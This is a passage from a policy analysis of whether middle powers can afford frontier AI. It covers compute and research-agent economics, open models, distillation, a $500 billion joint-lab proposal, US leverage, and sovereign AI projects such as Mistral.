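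The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the pay figures come from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be badly off.

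By the second measure, a country that trains models a tenth the size of the leader's, with a tenth of the research compute, can run just as many experiments near the size of its own models. With enough agents, it could then improve its small models as fast as the leader improves its large ones. Having fewer chips would make its models smaller but wouldn't slow its research. How much this helps depends on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones.

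The question was still open in September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 findings inconclusive and report finding no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running agents. Ideally, they write, companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Companies could do this more cheaply with AI agents in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A national laboratory could ask its own managers the same question before deciding whether to spend its next grant on chips or people.

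*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for trials with randomised compute budgets. For now, it uses an elasticity of 1 with a weight on compute of about two-thirds. With those numbers, a leader with ten times the compute and the same labour would produce 4.6 times as much as the follower. Tadepalli reports that economists who model the effect of AI on growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at a less favourable 0.5 to 0.67, but they take these figures largely from estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

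Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such values are too low. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights, this would mean AI software could never progress more than about six times as fast as today on existing chips, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. Forethought finds any limit below ten times implausible, because so many researchers could design better and smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas extra thought would help a washing machine factory much less.

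Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It then responds to the view that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. The number of such experiments that the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. Forethought thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

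This is a judgement from a rough research note, and it rests partly on conversations with AI researchers. I still give the arguments some weight, because the manufacturing figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and research agents could change it a thousandfold. But even in Forethought's range, a leader with ten times the compute and equal labour stays roughly three to six times ahead in the example above. The leader can also use any method for saving compute that the follower can.

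Two studies of real agents give some idea of how much compute now affects their results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares 312 runs of the same agent with the same open model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But an agent may carry on for longer because its search is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that more compute would have improved the weaker runs.

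*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a more direct test. OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research problems on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of the weaker A6000. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experiment design held the agent back, not a lack of computing power. The test is small, and automated reviewers tend to rate agents' papers more generously than people do. But in the speedrun, too, careful experiments worked better than numerous ones.

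If agents still waste many of their experiments, a shortage of chips may hold a follower back less today than the formula implies. The shortage would hold it back more as agents improve, because better experimenters can get more out of extra chips.

### Whether efficiency gains spread

Followers don't have to discover everything themselves, because many better algorithms become public. These algorithms and falling chip prices reduce the cost of training a model to any given standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises objects in photographs with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

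Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can get better performance for the same money (the performance effect). A follower can now build what only the leader could build before, but the leader can use its larger budget to build something better, so it still reaches new abilities first. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others, and they may keep some of their best methods secret.

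The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer gives much advantage.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a similar limit applies to language models in general. It compares a developer that always has $1,000 to spend on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Each year, both can buy 1.4 times more computing per dollar than the year before, and better algorithms let them use it 2.8 times more efficiently.

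The argument for convergence depends on diminishing returns. Some of a language model's error in predicting text will always remain, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.155), where C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so halving that remainder takes almost 90 times as much compute. The developer that spends more pulls ahead at first, but both approach the same minimum error and the gap between them closes. The gap peaks after a little over three years by the paper's formula, or after about ten years with an older estimate of how fast returns diminish.

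The evidence from real models was mixed. Gundlach and his co-authors found that cheap commercial models, which cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (pieces of words), had rapidly closed in on the best models in a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models of a fixed size with the best, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and for training on data that models generate themselves. Both let a model go beyond imitating human text, so there may be no common minimum for everyone to approach. This is a serious gap in the argument because developers rely on reinforcement learning to build research agents.

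A second problem is the assumption that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same three researchers and others, casts doubt on this assumption. Algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. To find the sources of that gain, the team removed individual innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for the ones they didn't test, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

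Most of the remaining gain seems to come from innovations that save more compute as models get larger. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the team's experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extended the trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated that an early form of the transformer would be 352 times more efficient than the LSTM. If these figures are right, a developer with a small budget has gained far less from a decade of research than the leaders have.

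The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how well the old LSTM design would have scaled, which few people have studied, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. But if the finding is even roughly right, it creates another difficulty for a country with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A follower whose agents can run only small experiments could therefore discard a method as important as the transformer.

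Some of the disagreement about convergence comes from measuring different things. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between a big spender and a small one eventually closes if the measure of performance has an upper limit. Without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

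Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so cheap models will eventually serve this engineer about as well as expensive ones. The other wants to give the agent the longest project possible. Project length has no upper limit, so this engineer always benefits from a better model. The first engineer can therefore be satisfied with a model that the second considers far behind.

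A ministry that needs documents translated correctly is like the first engineer. A national laboratory trying to stay a steady distance behind the leaders is closer to the second, because there is always a harder research problem, and part of the reward goes to whoever solves it first. Even where the gap closes, it may take a long time to do so. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap on a measure with an upper limit widens before it narrows. The small developer also has to keep benefiting from new algorithms and chips, which is easier if other companies publish what they find.

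### Running, adapting or replacing an open model

A country can run an open model as it is, post-train it, or use it to help build a new one. These options require very different numbers of chips.

To run a model, a laboratory has to fit all of the model's weights into the memory of its chips. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least ten chips. Using eight bits per parameter preserves the weights more exactly but needs at least twenty chips.

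Ten chips would leave almost no working memory, which has to hold everything each agent has read and written during its task. For research agents, these records get long. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a more realistic minimum is two servers, which would leave about 850 gigabytes free. Serving many agents at a useful speed takes more chips, and the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 are a better guide to what a working installation needs.

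One copy of the model can serve many agents at once. In a laboratory with 368 chips, the number the Thomson team used, a copy would take up 4% of the chips if it ran on 16 of them and 17% if it ran on 64. Most middle powers can therefore host even a very large open model, which already gives them research labour that they control. But the model doesn't improve until someone trains it further or releases a better one.

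Post-training needs more memory because the laboratory has to store extra information about each parameter while it adjusts the weights. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter. The model above would therefore need 45 terabytes, or about 318 chips, not counting working memory. Laboratories can avoid most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, or by starting from a smaller model.

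Post-training experiments can be quite small. A laboratory with 368 chips could provide the 3,000 chip-hours of an InnovationEval attempt in just over eight hours. Much of the remaining work is labour, such as writing practice tasks, cleaning examples and checking answers. Forethought argues that some ways of improving AI depend less on compute than others, and that researchers with plenty of labour will choose those. Post-training fits that description. Its main drawback is that when a better base model comes out, the laboratory can keep its data and tests but has to repeat the training.

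The most ambitious use of the open model is to help build its successor. Agents can do much of the coding and data work and test design changes, and the model can generate practice problems and worked answers. The country would then know what went into its base model and no longer depend on a foreign developer for the next version. But the country needs chips for the training run and all the experiments before it.

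Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that didn't directly shape a released model. They report similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of models from the American non-profit Ai2, so developers far smaller than OpenAI also seem to need compute for experiments. A follower with the same proportions would need ten times as much compute as the final run alone. Good agents could reduce this total by choosing experiments more carefully, but they could also increase it by proposing more ideas worth testing.

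### Distillation as a short cut

A follower can skip some of these experiments through distillation. The follower collects many questions and tasks, has a stronger "teacher" model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. The student learns from good solutions without having to find them by trial and error, and the follower doesn't have to work out how the teacher learned to produce them.

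Buying worked solutions from a teacher model can be very cheap. A million solutions of 5,000 tokens each come to five billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 if the teacher's developer charged $10 per million tokens. The follower would also have to pay to check the answers and train the student.

Distillation works better when the follower has the teacher's weights, because the follower can then compute the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A student trained to match all of these probabilities learns much more from each example than one trained only on the token the teacher chose. The developer of a closed model can withhold the probabilities.

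It can make distillation harder in other ways. Its terms of service can forbid customers from using the answers to train competing models. It can show only a summary of the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which is often the most useful part to copy. It can limit how much each customer may ask and close accounts whose questions look like an attempt to collect training data. It can also sell its strongest model only to approved customers.

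A determined company can get around some of these measures, for example by spreading its questions over many accounts. This would be riskier for a national laboratory. If the developer found out, it could cut off the laboratory and perhaps other customers in the same country, and the government might face a diplomatic dispute.

A developer cannot withdraw an open teacher model that the laboratory has already downloaded, although the licence may restrict how the laboratory uses the model's outputs. Distillation is unlikely to give the laboratory a more capable model than the teacher, but it can produce a smaller one that does most of the same work on fewer chips. This is valuable if running agents takes up much of the laboratory's computing power. If experiments are the main constraint, the earlier example suggests that more efficient agents will add little.

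## What would a frontier programme cost, alone or together?

To build a frontier model, a country would have to pay for chips, electricity, staff and research. If it adapted an existing model instead, the company that built that model would already have done the most expensive research. Proposals for sharing the cost of a frontier model between countries range from tens of billions of dollars to about $500 billion.

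### How many chips middle powers have

Analysts compare stocks of different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data.

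If these shares apply to Stanford's total, the world outside the United States and China hosts roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, more than any single AI developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Still, middle powers and other countries together seem to host enough chips for a frontier laboratory. But these chips are spread across dozens of countries, belong to many owners and are mostly in use for other work.

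Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, one of the largest public machines, has 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had about seventy times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A one-off purchase also quickly becomes small relative to new sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, an order equal to 10% of one quarter's sales would equal less than 2% of a quarter's sales two years later.

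Total data centre capacity understates the American lead in AI computing power. BCG (2026), a consultancy, counts more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union (EU), which puts the EU at almost a quarter of the American total. But most data centres store files and run websites, and BCG acknowledges that it has no capacity figures specific to AI. It also cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, although by BCG's count it has only about 1.6 times as much data centre capacity.

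### Whose chips they are

National shares usually show where chips are, which is weak evidence of who decides how they are used. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions it tracks in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor headquarters by itself gives a government control.

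Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These American companies have data centres in many countries, so they own some of the chips located in Europe and Asia. A host government can tax and regulate these data centres, but it cannot tell the owner to set aside half the chips for a national research project.

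OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, under long contracts that give them the control they need. A middle power could do the same, but the provider would probably be an American company subject to American law.

A country that buys its chips instead of renting them no longer depends on a cloud provider, but it still depends on the chip supplier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry. Its cluster will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Brookings notes that it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The US government could hardly switch off machines in Japan, but it could block the next order, and a frontier project needs new chips every year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose index Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that about 70% of sovereign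 AI projects have a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

### The price of a training run and of a year's research

The most quoted cost is the final training run. Woodward and Rogoyski put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026-generation models and expect it to reach $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. They rely partly on a consultancy's figures, but the forecast fits Epoch AI's estimate that the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

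A year of frontier research costs far more than a single training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If it does the same in 2026, research and training will take about $25 billion, not counting salaries. A $500 million training run would be 2% of that, so a government that budgeted only for the run would badly underestimate the cost of competing.

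Electricity is a separate problem because new supply can take years to arrange. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 0.13 to 0.18 gigawatts (GW). The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 550,000 chips, which would draw 0.7 to 1 GW at the same rate per chip. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough electricity for about 1.5 million American homes.

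Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that all of Europe's AI data centres together will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. The total would rise to almost 21 GW by 2031, with 37% in France, assuming developers complete most of their announced projects. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Only a state that wants a current frontier model would have to spend these sums. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

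### Researchers, and what agents can do in their place

Middle powers have produced many of the best AI researchers but employ far fewer of them. The United States and China employ about 70% of the world's top machine learning researchers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports more encouragingly that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in a country outside the United States and China. But that count includes people who have left, such as a Canadian who has spent ten years at a company in California, so it measures how many researchers a project could try to bring home rather than how many are already there.

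Bringing them home would be expensive. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what a frontier project outside the two leading countries would take, Anton Leicht guesses at three levels of pay:

- About seven founders would need guaranteed packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars each, or $2.5 billion in total.
- About 150 senior researchers would earn $5 million to $8 million a year.
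- About 3,000 technical staff would cost around $40 billion over four years.

Compensating recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers would add at least $10 billion. Leicht offers these numbers only as an order of magnitude, and they are rough. The last group's pay is $3.3 million per person per year, almost ten times what Epoch AI estimates a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns, partly because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. Leicht also budgets $10 billion for 150 people at $8 million a year, which would cost less than $5 billion over four years.

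Besides their skill, the recruits would bring unpublished methods from their previous laboratories. Leicht calls such hiring a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. He expects it to yield less knowledge over time, because the leading companies increasingly keep their teams separate and their own AI systems reduce the need for people to exchange information.

Research agents relieve some of this shortage, because they can do much of the coding and run many of the experiments that the 3,000 technical staff would otherwise handle. They are much less able to replace the founders and senior researchers, who decide which ideas deserve a month on most of the project's chips. Even the best closed models have done badly when asked to invent a training method. Agents also lack experience of very large training runs. The leading companies publish little about what goes wrong when a hundred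 thousand chips train one model for weeks, so an open model can't have learned much about this from public text. A laboratory with a few hundred chips can't give its agents or its staff any practice with runs of that size.

Talent and computing power also depend on each other. Good researchers are unlikely to join a laboratory where they would have fewer chips than in their current job, and a government will hesitate to buy chips before it has anyone who can use them. Leicht would therefore approach the founders first, with firm funding, and have them recruit the rest.

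### The $500 billion project

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, just after the American export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. He argues that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and if the United States can't be relied on to share it, then other countries need a frontier model of their own at almost any price. He invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan could never work.

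No single middle power could fund a frontier programme alone. At $500 billion over four years, it would average $125 billion a year, close to 4% of France's annual output but less than 1% of the EU's. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founding members of a joint programme. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would reliably join, because they depend so much on the United States for security. Each member would irreversibly commit most of its money, staff and infrastructure, to discourage it from leaving.

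The laboratory would be organised like the American companies, with a small group of founders in charge, because Leicht thinks there is no time to experiment with other structures. It would absorb staff and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not their management or their brands, which he thinks have lost credibility with top researchers. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of about ministerial rank to handle politics and security and keep officials out of the research.

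Leicht's cost estimates, largest first, are:

| Item | Cost over four years, $ billion |
|---|---:|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Supercomputers and rented chips to use until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
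| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chip estimate matters most. Leicht expects the chips to need 5 to 6 GW, around three times what all of Europe's AI data centres will have at the end of 2026. That capacity would cost about $200 billion to $240 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Leicht's estimate is higher because an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market would pay more, which seems reasonable.

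The total could still be too low. Spread over four years, the chips and data centres would cost about $70 billion to $75 billion a year. OpenAI is already spending $50 billion a year on compute, and another year of threefold growth would take it to $150 billion. Leicht allows for some growth, and the project could use most of its chips for research because it would have few customers to serve at first. But the total assumes a fairly prompt start, and Leicht expects every six months of delay to add around $100 billion.

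Most of the money would have to come from treasuries, public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, because none of these countries has a large enough private investment market. In return, the public would own the laboratory and could sell part of it later. European governments held stakes in the aircraft maker Airbus in much the same way. Leicht expects a first, weaker model within months of the data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after the project's launch if all goes well.

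The project would then need customers. OpenAI and its rivals pay for research partly out of sales to consumers and businesses, and European technology companies have rarely grown to that scale. Leicht would start with government departments and companies that need high security, and he accepts that members might have to push their industries towards the project's models. Any company that switched would be worse off if those models were not as good as American ones.

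### American pressure and the threats against it

The United States would have several ways to stop such a project. It could refuse to export the chips, almost all of which would come from one American company. It could restrict the coding agents the project relied on at the start. It could also threaten tariffs, reduce security cooperation, or offer one member data centres and guaranteed access to American models in exchange for leaving the project.

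Brookings lists similar measures, including licence conditions on advanced chips and tighter rules on who may rent them through the cloud. It also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, joining Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains, is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a new Chinese-led organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover an allied AI laboratory. It is unclear whether the letter was sent.

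Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip exports, the coalition would withhold things the American industry needs, such as raw materials, the Dutch machines that print advanced chips and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government. Nvidia would lose supplies and a large customer, so it would have good reason to lobby for exports to continue. The coalition would ask only to keep buying chips, and Washington might agree if it didn't expect the project to succeed.

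South Korea could give the coalition much of its leverage, but Leicht doubts it would join. BCG estimates that the country makes roughly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Without South Korea, the coalition's leverage would depend heavily on the Dutch machines. Brookings opposes any threat to withhold such supplies, arguing that it would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

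Chips are scarce, so a programme might struggle to get enough of them even if Washington did not intervene. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in October 2025 Nvidia had an expected order backlog of $500 billion for its two newest chip families, and that its chief executive later spoke of selling at least $1 trillion worth. A new buyer that wanted 3 million chips would have to outbid customers who have been ordering for years.

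Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. A finance minister would have to borrow for a speculative technology with no proven customers, under American pressure, while AI grew less popular with voters. A project that fell short would leave the coalition with one more company a few months behind the leaders. He also thinks governments would be tempted to fund a cheaper version, and that if they did they might as well not start, because the case for the project depends on reaching the frontier.

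### Cheaper ways to pool

The OECD.AI post is far more optimistic about joint projects. It compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and then each run the model on their own chips, so no other member could see their data. This is a good reason to pool resources for experiments as well as for the final training run, because countries that share a laboratory need to make each discovery only once.

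The post concludes that a group of mid-sized economies can still afford frontier training, but it counts only the hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run. Leicht also counts the research behind the run and the infrastructure for both. The post cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that a developer can approach the leaders with less money. Leicht replies that the low figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final run. Mistral offers little support either, since BCG puts its models about three to ten months behind the frontier.

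The post cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as models for cooperation. It also describes work by France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol on training one model across several centres while each keeps its own data. This could make governments more willing to share, but it wouldn't give them more chips.

Brookings draws a more specific lesson from Airbus, which had a company responsible for building the aircraft, a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one body had to deliver, and it produced no competitor to the American cloud companies. A joint AI project would need to be set up like Airbus from the beginning, and frontier research leaves less time to sort out governance than building aircraft did.

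The EU has the largest public scheme for shared AI infrastructure. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Governments and the EU would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Seven sites would have about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number in Leicht's plan. Brookings doesn't expect the first site to open before about mid-2028. The sites would also serve many users, so no single laboratory could count on using all the chips.

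Canada and Germany have a smaller joint venture, led by companies. In 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha, the two countries' leading developers of AI for businesses, announced a $20 billion merger. BCG thinks it could attract other countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers but are too small to build one. The merged company could share engineers and sell in both markets. But the $20 billion is the size of the deal, not a research budget, and OpenAI will spend more than twice as much on compute in 2026. The merged company makes most sense as a supplier of models that are good enough for companies and ministries. Leicht would buy the company for its staff.

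### What open research agents would change

Leicht regards access to coding agents as one of the hardest parts of starting the project. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models, and other companies could do the same. The project's researchers would work much more slowly than their competitors until it had a good model of its own. Leicht proposes paying American companies a premium for access, about $3 billion over the first 18 months, before Washington takes the project seriously.

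Open models offer a second solution. The project could download Kimi K3 and run it on its own chips, and no American company or agency could take it away. Moonshot recommends 64 chips per copy, so if the project had all 3 million chips, just 1% of them could run about 470 copies, each of which can serve many agents.

These agents would be worse than the ones the leaders use. In METR's small trial, people with a model only a few months older took almost twice as long to do the same engineering task. The strongest open models are also Chinese, which would be awkward for a coalition of democracies whose main purpose is security. An American open model would avoid that problem but put the project further behind. Even so, a slower agent that nobody can withdraw would be a useful backup for the first year or two, and it would make an American threat to cut off coding agents much less serious.

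Open agents would hardly change the project's cost. Even on the very generous assumption that they did all the work of the 3,000 technical staff and replaced the American agents, the project would save $43 billion, less than a tenth of the total. Chips, data centres, rented computing power and electricity would still cost well over $300 billion. Agents might reduce that by choosing better experiments, but the leaders can use their own agents to do the same. Open models therefore remove one of Washington's two AI-specific threats but leave the other, the control of chips, as strong as before.

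Open research-automating models matter more to countries with smaller ambitions. A national laboratory that adapts existing models may need only a few hundred chips, so engineers would be a large part of its cost. A country might be able to afford such a laboratory only if agents let ten people do the work of thirty. More ambitious programmes spend a larger share of their budget on things that open models can't replace.

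### The case for not building

Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers should adapt frontier AI instead of building it, and point out that these countries have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. They recommend that governments seek durable guarantees of access to foreign models, reform public services and hold on to parts of the economy that AI makes more valuable. They warn that a government that neglects these tasks could be left waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives". Forethought similarly advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and to insist on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies.

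Woodward and Rogoyski add that states with little existing capability would divert scarce money from investments that do far more for their security. They also note that American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to keep foreign customers.

The obvious objection is what happened in June 2026. The order was meant to stop foreigners from using two models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's commercial interest in serving its customers didn't prevent the suspension. A country that follows Leicht and Ball's advice and builds its hospitals and tax offices around American models would lose more if this happened again.

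Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. But Leicht's project would cost perhaps ten times as much, and the coalition would have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, whereas a navigation system can do the same job for decades.

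The fast follower is a middle option between full dependence and the $500 billion project, but Leicht thinks it fails either way. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower can't study them and falls further behind. If it doesn't, countries would do better to import them. This argument leaves out the situation that has actually occurred, in which access is usually available but can stop without warning. If access stopped, a follower's model that was several months old would keep essential services running until it returned. Leicht accepts that followers have such uses and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, as long as nobody mistakes them for a solution to his worst case.

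Brookings proposes that middle powers pool only what needs scale, including some large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about having the best model. Governments could create demand by buying these systems themselves, since public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Middle powers would use open models where they can be adapted securely and cheaply, and keep open models in reserve in case they lost access to closed ones.

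Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Large-scale EU borrowing would need unanimous agreement, and repayment of the last round begins in 2028. But even half-finished, the Brookings plan would leave members with data centres, trained engineers and systems at work in their hospitals and factories, whereas Leicht's project has to reach the frontier to justify its cost.

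## What have France, India and South Korea built?

By mid-2026, 67 countries outside the United States and China were backing at least one sovereign AI project. Most of these projects provide computing power, and few produce an internationally competitive model. France, India and South Korea have gone further than most because each has developers that train large models from scratch.

### What governments are paying for

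The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks government-backed investment in domestic AI infrastructure, models and data. It excludes the United States and China, and had 185 entries by June 2026. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% of them involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% models and 9% datasets. Infrastructure accounted for 80% of the projects that began in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

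Most of this infrastructure still relies on American suppliers. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the UAE and Japan alone account for almost two-thirds. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

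These totals don't show how much governments have built, because they combine early plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and it is often unclear from the underlying documents which category a figure belongs to. Individual entries are more informative. Spain's 1HealthAI has a budget of $97 million, but it is still in development and its entry lists no chips. France's Adastra2, an extension of a public supercomputer, cost €25 million and has been running since 2024 with 112 AMD chips.

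About 63 of the projects involve models, and 25 of those disclose the open model they started from. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, followed by models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba. Chinese models were rare before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in six countries. All of them come from Alibaba or 01.AI, so the disclosed bases don't include Kimi K3, the open model that did best in Prime Intellect's research contest. Governments have mostly chosen a base that their developers could teach a national language, and have shown little sign of choosing one for its ability to do research.

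About 40% of the model projects now train from scratch, and their number has roughly doubled every year. CNAS reports that all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

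### France

France's position depends mostly on one private company, Mistral AI, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. It has trained its own base models from the start. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Mistral has kept some other models closed, including several that were its strongest at the time.

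In September 2025 the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and gave it more private funding than almost any other AI developer in Europe. OpenAI will spend about €1.7 billion on computing every two weeks in 2026.

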